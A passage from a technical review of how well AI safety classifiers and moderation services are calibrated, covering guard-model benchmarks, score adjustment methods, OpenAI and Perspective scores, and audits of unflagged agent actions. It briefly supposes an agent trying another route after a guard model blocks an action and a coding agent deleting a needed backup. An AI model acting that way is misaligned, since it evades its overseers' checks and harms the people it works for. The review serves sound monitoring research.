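The model and the test cases are the same within each row, so the last two columns differ only because of the fitting data. In every row, a hundred similar examples did better than 450 from elsewhere. For Llama Guard 2 and 3, the T fitted on XSTest made the ECE on responses worse.

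The fitting data therefore explain part of the difference between the two experiments, but probably not all. Even the better fit lowered the ECE by only 18% to 30%, compared with 64% (a factor of 2.8) in the other experiment. The error rates that Liu and colleagues report imply that Llama Guard classified about 72% of the WildGuardMix test prompts correctly. A large enough T would have brought its average confidence down to 72%, yet an ECE of 0.199 remained.

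One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues tried no value of T above 5. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used the same maximum in *Guarding the Meaning*, and the fitted T reached it for both Llama Guard 3 models they tested, so a higher T might have done better. The models may also have been more accurate on the 100 fitting examples than on the test prompts, which would make the fitted T too low. Hu has released four guard models' scores for individual items, so other researchers could check whether guard models gain as much as general ones when the fitting and test items come from the same pool.

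Llama Guard's errors on WildGuardMix also show why a higher T might not be enough. It missed 60.9% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones. About 33% of the prompts it labelled safe were therefore unsafe, as were about 93% of those it labelled unsafe. Suppose, for simplicity, that temperature scaling gave it a confidence of 0.72 in every answer. That confidence would be right on average, but P(unsafe) would be 0.28 for the prompts it labelled safe and 0.72 for those it labelled unsafe, and both values are too low. Platt scaling could fit both groups exactly, with a constant of about 0.91.

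### Adjusting scores without labels

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021 for general language models, needs only an input with no content. Liu and colleagues used a single space. The method divides each label's probability by the probability that the label got for the space, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the guard model gives the space a P(unsafe) of p₀, this comes to

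new odds = old odds × (1 − p₀) / p₀.

The adjustment always brings the space's score to 0.5. Llama Guard initially gives the space a score of 0.245, so the adjustment multiplies the model's odds by 3.1 and raises a score of 0.2 to 0.44. WildGuard initially gives it 0.005, so the adjustment multiplies the odds by 199 and raises a score of 0.2 to 0.98.

A space is harmless, so a guard model's low score for it is not a sign of bias. Contextual calibration corrects for that score anyway, which makes sense only if the model should be undecided when it has no evidence. The correction lowered WildGuard's ECE from 0.063 to 0.001 on HarmBench, which contains only unsafe prompts, but raised it from 0.198 to 0.390 on ToxicChat, where most prompts are safe.

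Batch calibration replaces p₀ with the average P(unsafe) over a batch of unlabelled cases. This removes the average as a bias, even when the average matches the base rate. The 1,000 actions with calibrated scores of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 average 0.21, so batch calibration would change the scores to 0.07, 0.48 and 0.90 and raise the ECE from 0 to 0.15.

The table compares the methods by their average ECE on the four prompt datasets that contain both labels and that Liu and colleagues didn't use to fit T.

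| Guard model | No adjustment | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.196 | 0.190 | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.228 | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.225 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.228 | 0.220 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 0.188 | 0.200 | 0.149 | 0.217 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.193 |
| WildGuard | 0.213 | 0.200 | 0.357 | 0.224 |

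Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts because it had the lowest average calibration error across all seven datasets for four of the six guard models. Two of those datasets contain only unsafe prompts, where any method that raises scores will look good. On the four mixed datasets, contextual calibration clearly helped only Llama Guard and Aegis Guard Defensive. It lowered the scores of Aegis Guard Defensive, which assigns a P(unsafe) of 0.706 to an input containing only a space.

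Temperature scaling made the two Aegis models worse calibrated here. Liu and colleagues name these two as the prompt guards that are not overconfident, so moving their scores towards 0.5 was probably the wrong correction.

In response classification, contextual calibration did the most harm to the guard models that gave a blank prompt and response the lowest P(unsafe). Five models gave the blank a P(unsafe) below 0.11, and the average ECE of each rose by between 0.066 and 0.219. MD-Judge had the lowest average ECE before any adjustment, at 0.114, and contextual calibration raised it to 0.333. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of all nine models except MD-Judge, but only by 0.005 to 0.033.

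Batch calibration did badly where one label was much more common than the other. On ToxicChat, where 13% of the prompts are toxic, it raised the ECE of Aegis Guard Permissive from 0.082 to 0.279. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 0.044 to 0.252. Liu and colleagues suspect the uneven labels are the reason. An operator whose traffic is 99% safe should expect the same problem and would need an estimate of the base rate to fix it.

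### Scoring the text instead of the verdict

Adjusting scores can't add information that the guard model never used, but different training might. Hu compared Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version trained further to reason before it answers. ECE was 0.368 for the first model and 0.109 for the second, while accuracy rose from 54% to 82% and the false alarm rate fell from 85% to 17%. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy or the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the reasoning before each answer, and it rests on a single run.

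*Safety Reconstructed* changes what the guard model predicts. Its model, LLaDA-Guard, is built on LLaDA, a language model trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next word. To judge a prompt, LLaDA-Guard hides about 15% of it and predicts the hidden words twice, once given the label "unsafe" and once given the label "safe". If the actual words are more probable given "unsafe", it classifies the prompt as unsafe. To judge a response, it hides parts of the response and keeps the whole prompt visible.

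The score is the difference between two log-likelihoods,

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe),

so e^s is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the text is under "unsafe" than under "safe". Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the base-rate odds, which are 1 when the base rates are equal. This gives

P(unsafe) = e^s / (1 + e^s).

With equal base rates, which match the training data's 20,000 safe and 20,000 unsafe examples, a text that is four times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe" scores 0.8. If only 1% of texts were unsafe, the same ratio would imply a probability of 3.9%.

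LLaDA-Guard only estimates the likelihoods. It hides three random selections of words for each label and averages the results, which takes six runs of the model instead of one. On validation data, using several selections consistently gave a lower ECE than using one. The developers trained the model with log loss on the resulting score, plus a second loss that rewards predicting the hidden words given the correct label.

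LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875 over seven datasets. Llama Guard 3, the best of the 12 existing guard models, had 0.095, and Qwen3Guard 8B had 0.138. LLaDA-Guard also had the lowest average Brier score (0.085) and log loss (0.326). Without PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts, its average ECE was 0.077, compared with 0.088 for WildGuard, the best existing model on the remaining datasets. But LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its ECE was 0.160, more than twice Llama Guard 3's 0.071.

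The results also don't show that the new way of scoring is responsible, because LLaDA-Guard's underlying language model and training data differ from those of the other guard models as well. *Safety Reconstructed* compares the two ways of scoring with the same weights. Scoring the text gave an average AUPRC of 0.916 on five datasets, against 0.889 when the model predicted the verdict directly, as other guard models do. This comparison covers ranking and F1, not calibration, and it favours the new method because the developers trained those weights to score text. A fairer test would train the same language model on the same examples to predict verdicts, then compare the ECE of the two models. The developers ran all these tests on their own model, so independent replication would be valuable.

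### Training for the same score on every paraphrase

Pinneri and Louizos wanted guard models to give the same score to responses with the same meaning. One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a P(unsafe) of 0.02, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations.", a P(unsafe) of 0.59.

One training method has a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and discard any paraphrase that changes the meaning. The guard model scores every paraphrase of a response, and further training moves those scores towards a single target. This needs no safety labels, because the target is calculated from the guard model's own scores. When most of the scores are close together and a few are much safer, the target stays near the main group. When the scores are spread evenly, the target is slightly to the unsafe side of the middle.

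Pinneri and Louizos measured ECE on BeaverTails with and without this training, and with and without temperature scaling.

| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling only | Paraphrase training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
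| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |

The abstract claims a reduction in expected calibration error (ECE) of up to 40%, but paraphrase training alone reduced it by at most 35%. The training increased ECE for both Granite models and nearly doubled it for the smaller one. Combining the training with temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE for five of the six models. The sixth, Granite Guardian 2B, had its lowest ECE with neither method applied.

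Pinneri and Louizos see a deep connection between consistency and calibration. Some connection is plausible, because a guard model that reacts to irrelevant wording makes avoidable errors. But consistent scores can all be wrong. A model that scored every text 0.9 would be perfectly consistent, whatever share of the texts was actually unsafe. Their training does not compare the scores with how often texts are unsafe.

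The choice of target seems to affect calibration more than consistency itself does. Pinneri and Louizos tried three targets, and all of them made the scores more consistent. But the mean ECE of the six models stayed at 0.273 when the target was the average score of each set, rose to 0.287 with the median, and fell to 0.242 with their own target. Their target leans towards "unsafe" when the scores are spread evenly, which may have helped Llama Guard 3 simply by raising its scores. In tests by Liu and colleagues, that model missed 46% of the harmful BeaverTails responses and wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless ones, so higher scores would improve its calibration whether or not they were more consistent.

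### Adding calibration to the training loss

Pham and colleagues trained their own guard model, UniGuard, to be calibrated. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them in other formats, so that one case might appear as a prompt, a conversation and the record of an agent's work. They then trained Qwen3Guard 0.6B on all the versions with three losses, including log loss on the labels and a loss that teaches the model to represent different versions of the same case in similar ways.

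The third loss compares the model's confidence c in one version with r, the average probability it gives to the correct label in the other versions. Leaving out small margins within which errors cost nothing, the loss for one version is

λ_over × (c − r)² if c is larger than r, and λ_under × (r − c)² if c is smaller.

Suppose the model is 95% confident about a prompt but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% when the same case appears in other formats. The loss then pushes the 95% down. Pham and colleagues penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence (λ_over > λ_under) because a person can review a case on which the model is unsure, while a confident mistake gets no review. This favours confidence that is somewhat too low over confidence that is right on average. The target r is also an average of the model's own probabilities, so it needn't equal the share of cases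 the model gets right.

On agent trajectories, UniGuard's ECE was 0.079, against 0.492 for the model it started from, but much of that improvement comes from better verdicts. A version trained without the calibration loss is a fairer comparison because its F1 on trajectories was almost the same as UniGuard's (66.0% against 66.4%). Pham and colleagues also tried three other calibration methods, including Thermometer, a separate model that learns to predict a suitable temperature for a new task.

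| Calibration method | ECE, ATBench | ECE, PolicyGuardBench | ECE, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.264 | 0.381 | 0.254 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.224 | 0.207 | 0.123 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.176 | 0.186 | 0.098 |
| Thermometer | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.090 |
| Calibration loss | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.059 |

This is good evidence that a training loss can improve calibration without much effect on accuracy. Temperature scaling was at a disadvantage because Pham and colleagues fitted T on their synthetic cases and tested it on benchmarks in other formats. Fitting T on a few hundred examples from each benchmark might have closed much of the gap, but they didn't report doing this.

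The rows also don't seem to come from one model with different adjustments. Temperature scaling can't change a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but F1 on PolicyGuardBench was 66.8% with no calibration method and 64.7% with temperature scaling. Differences between training runs may therefore explain part of the smaller gaps, such as the one between Thermometer and the calibration loss.

On ordinary prompts and responses, the training made almost no difference. The average ECE over eight tests was 0.065 for both UniGuard and the model it started from, and on BeaverTails ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.031. The training helped only on formats that the original model handled badly.

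## What deployed classifiers show about their scores

There is much less public evidence on how well deployed safety classifiers are calibrated than there is for rain forecasts, the best-known case of probabilities that people check against outcomes every day. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, according to the review *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, looked at results from operational and experimental forecasting in the United States and concluded that forecasters can give such probabilities reliably ("reliable" means calibrated in meteorology).

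### Why rain is easier to check

Rain is common, so forecasters build up a useful record quickly. A forecaster who says 20% on 50 days a year has 500 such days after ten years, and about 100 of them should be wet. A busy guard model may score more cases in an hour than a forecaster does in a year, but if only one in 1,000 is unsafe, any sample small enough for people to label will contain few unsafe cases.

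Whether a chatbot's answer was unsafe depends on a policy and on who applies it, whereas hardly anyone disputes a rain gauge reading. Rain forecasts can also be checked within a day, but some harm from AI systems shows up late. For example, a coding agent might delete a backup that nobody needs until months later.

The biggest difference from weather forecasting is that a guard model's score can affect what happens next. Forecasters find out each day whether it rained, whatever they predicted. An operator usually blocks an action that scores 0.9, so nobody sees what it would have done. The agent may then try another route to the same goal, just as a user may reword a blocked request.

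One advantage of guard models is that an operator can keep labelled cases and score them again whenever the model changes.

### What OpenAI says its scores mean

OpenAI's Moderation API is a free service that scores text and images for 13 kinds of harm, such as harassment and violence. OpenAI's description of these scores has changed over time. A user in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes an older guide in which OpenAI told developers that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

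OpenAI changed its position when it released a new moderation model in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the scores now represent the probability of a policy violation more accurately and will be more consistent across future models. The developer version, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, uses the word "calibrated" and explains that a threshold set on one model should therefore work much the same on the next.

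OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, is more cautious. It defines each score as the model's "confidence" that the input belongs to a category, and doesn't call the scores probabilities or calibrated. It also warns that developers may need to recalibrate their own rules based on the scores, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Other companies have repeated the stronger claim. For example, *OpenAI Moderation*, part of Mozilla.ai's software documentation, describes the scores as calibrated.

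OpenAI's published figures don't show which description is right. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports AUPRC, which measures ranking, for each category. The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The document gives no calibration error, false alarm rate or base rate, and its evaluations date from the model's release in 2024.

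Differences in AUPRC between categories are hard to interpret without base rates. Every subcategory has a lower AUPRC than its parent category, such as 0.711 for threatening hate and 0.790 for hate in general. The model may be worse at ranking the subcategories, or they may be rarer in the test data, which also lowers AUPRC.

The error rates that Anthropic publishes for Claude Code's auto mode don't describe calibration either.

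### A check that needs no labels

OpenAI defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so the probability that a text is threatening harassment can't exceed the probability that it is harassment. The table gives the scores from OpenAI's 2024 sample response and from a text that a forum user tested on the new model.

| Category | OpenAI's sample | Forum user's text |
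|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.298 | 0.893 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.631 | 0.920 |
| Hate | 0.011 | 0.880 |
| Threatening hate | 0.006 | 0.921 |

In both columns, the score for threatening harassment is higher than the score for harassment. The sample may be only illustrative, but the user's text shows the same pattern, and its score for threatening hate is also higher than its score for hate.

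Both categories could still be calibrated. Perhaps 63% of all texts that score 0.631 for threatening harassment contain it, and 30% of all texts that score 0.298 for harassment contain harassment. But a developer who sees both scores for one text can't read both as probabilities for that text, because at least one must be wrong for texts with that pair of scores.

The forum user also compared the new model's scores with the old one's. The score for graphic violence fell from 0.464 to 0.176, while the score for self-harm rose from 0.00006 to 0.0047, almost 80 times as high. Changes this large show why a developer shouldn't have carried thresholds over from the old model, although one text isn't enough to tell which model is better calibrated.

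The API also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category, but the flag doesn't help much in interpreting the score. A contributor to the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* says that OpenAI doesn't publish the flag thresholds and that they are not 0.5.

### A year of Perspective scores

The best field evidence comes from the Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective's documentation has described the score as a probability, so a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would mean that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

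Wu and Resnick tested the scores on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube comments about news stories. They chose about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021 to cover the whole range of scores. Five crowdworkers labelled each comment, and it counted as toxic if a majority labelled it toxic.

Perspective's scores were too high on all three platforms, at every point on the fitted curves. For example, fewer than half of the comments scored 0.5 were toxic. The curves also differed between platforms, and a comment scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two.

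Part of the gap could come from the choice of event, since the share of people who would call a comment toxic differs from the chance that a majority of five people would. If 30% of people would call each comment in a group toxic, a majority of a five-person panel would do so for only 16% of the comments. If 70% of people would, the panel figure rises to 84%. A score that correctly gave the share of people would therefore overstate the chance of a majority calling the comment toxic when the score is below 0.5, and understate it when the score is above 0.5. Wu and Resnick's curves lie below the diagonal everywhere, so this difference can't be the whole explanation. The crowdworkers may also have been more tolerant than the people who labelled Perspective's training data.

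In May 2022, Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective had started giving many comments much lower scores. They rescored the labelled comments from 2021 with the new version and fitted a second curve without needing new labels. The new scores were closer to the observed frequencies but still too high.

The change had a large effect on the weekly estimates of how common toxic comments were in 2022. Estimates made by adding up the raw scores were far too high all year and fell abruptly in May. An operator who hid every comment above a fixed score would have started hiding fewer that month, even if people were writing the same things as before.

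Wu and Resnick made two adjusted estimates. One assumed that comments with a given score were toxic as often as in the labelled sample, with a separate curve for each version. The other assumed that toxic and non-toxic comments each kept their distribution of scores.

The first estimate changed only slightly in May, rising on Reddit and YouTube and falling on Twitter/X, while the second dropped sharply. Actual toxicity probably didn't fall much in the week that Google changed its model, so the first assumption looks more plausible here. The choice of method also affected which platform looked more toxic in late 2022. It was Twitter/X under the first method and Reddit under the second.

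Each platform had thousands of comments a day, so chance added little uncertainty, much less than the difference between the two methods. But Wu and Resnick labelled no comments from 2022, so the smooth estimate in May is only indirect evidence that their curves still held. They suggest labelling a second sample from the later period to test this directly. They also suggest repeating the estimates with an unrelated classifier, since an assumption is more credible if two different classifiers give similar estimates under it.

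The study covers people's comments, not a chatbot's answers or an agent's actions, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to guard models. But operators who use a guard model through someone else's service also face the problem of the provider changing the model behind the score.

Such a service can also shut down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson for researchers who rely on such services for measurement. Anyone who has kept labelled comments can reuse them to recalibrate a replacement if it is meant to detect the same thing.

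### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

Companies also use scores to decide which verdicts a person should check. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model built for this. A language model first judges whether content breaks a rule, answering "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "inconclusive", for missing evidence or for an unclear rule. The second model then uses the token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence and whether it answered "inconclusive" to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. If the estimate is below a threshold, the answer goes to a human reviewer.

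The results come from two labelled datasets, not from live moderation, although the abstract mentions real-world workflows. One dataset has 1,680 English texts that OpenAI released, and the other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Bachar and colleagues also fixed the number of wrong answers in each test set (150 for the texts and 45 for the videos), so the tests don't show how often errors would occur in use.

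On the texts, the second model was better at picking out wrong answers. For answers from GPT-4o mini, its AUROC was 0.935, compared with 0.836 for the best simple measure of the model's certainty. On the videos, AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.887 for GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.752 to 0.683 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With only 45 errors per test, chance could explain some of this.

The reported savings are too large because the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It correctly leaves out the cost of a miss, but then also subtracts that cost from the total. The table recomputes the costs for the 900 answers from GPT-4o mini, of which 150 were wrong. The number of errors each method caught is inferred from the reported F1 scores. A missed error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, the ratio that Bachar and colleagues used.

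| Method | Answers reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed | Reported cost | Recomputed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every answer | 0 | 0 | 150 | $127 | 150 |
| Review if the top two labels are close | 331 | 117 | 33 | $132 | 245 |
| Second model | 148 | 105 | 45 | $38 | 140 |

The second model still costs 43% less than the simple rule, but only 7% less than trusting every answer. The reported figures suggest a saving of 70%. Reviews are expensive here. The second model would save much more if a missed error cost many times as much as a review.

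The double counting also affects the best threshold. If the estimates were true probabilities, a review costing 0.64 would be worthwhile only when the answer had more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The formula that Bachar and colleagues used makes the review seem worthwhile above 32%.

Bachar and colleagues describe the second model's estimates as calibrated and applied Platt scaling or isotonic regression, but they report no ECE, Brier score or reliability diagram. They also removed many of the correct answers before training, which made errors more common than in the original data. Unless a later step corrected for this, the estimated chance of error would be too high. The evidence supports using the second model to choose answers for review, but not reading its estimates as probabilities.

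### The cases nobody reviews

A company that uses a classifier for moderation can use reviewers' labels to learn over time how well calibrated it is, but only on the cases that reach a reviewer. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a language model that removes items it judges acceptable from a review queue in which most items are harmless. If it wrongly removes a harmful item, no reviewer sees the mistake.

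Suppose a guard model scores 100,000 agent actions and flags about 8,200. Reviewers check all the flagged actions and find 667 unsafe, or about 8%. Their check doesn't show how many of the other 91,800 actions are unsafe, so their records fit every row of the table equally well.

| Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, not flagged | Miss rate | Expected unsafe cases in 1,000 random unflagged actions |
|---|---|---|---|
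| 667 | 33 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 667 | 334 | 33% | 3.6 |
| 667 | 3,340 | 83% | 36 |

More labels from the flagged group would not help choose between the rows. User complaints and damage reports help somewhat, but they cover only harm that someone noticed and traced to the action. An operator who treated every action without a complaint as safe would make the low scores look better calibrated than they are.

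A random sample of unflagged actions closes the gap, because every unflagged action has a known chance of selection. If reviewers examine 1,000 of them and find four unsafe, the 95% interval for the total number of unsafe actions among all unflagged ones is about 140 to 940. That puts the miss rate between 18% and 58%, a wide range that still rules out the first and last rows. Estimating the total to within about 50% of its true value would take a sample of around 4,200 actions, because very low rates require large samples.

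The operator can also sample actions at some scores more heavily than others and weight the results to correct for it, as Pinterest does. Suppose that two thirds of the unflagged actions score 0.02 and the rest score 0.2, with 48 unsafe actions in the first group and 286 in the second. A random sample of 2,000 actions estimates the total of 334 with a standard error of about 124. Taking 500 from the lower group and 1,500 from the higher one reduces the standard error to about 108. This gain is modest, but the second sample also gives a much better estimate of the risk at 0.2.

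Wu and Resnick warn against using such a sample directly to calculate how scores are distributed within each class, because it contains too many cases from some score ranges. The same mistake would distort the false alarm and miss rates.

Reviewers who know that an action scored 0.02 may look at it less carefully, so the operator should hide the scores and mix the audit cases in with the flagged ones. Reviewers may also know what happened after an action the agent took, but they can judge a blocked action only from the proposal. To make the labels comparable, the operator could have reviewers judge every action from what was known when the agent proposed it, and record actual damage separately.

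A single audit also goes out of date. When the provider changes the guard model, the operator can immediately rescore the old audit cases, as Wu and Resnick did with Perspective. But if users or agents start behaving differently, the old cases no longer represent the traffic, and the operator needs a new random sample to learn what a low score now means.
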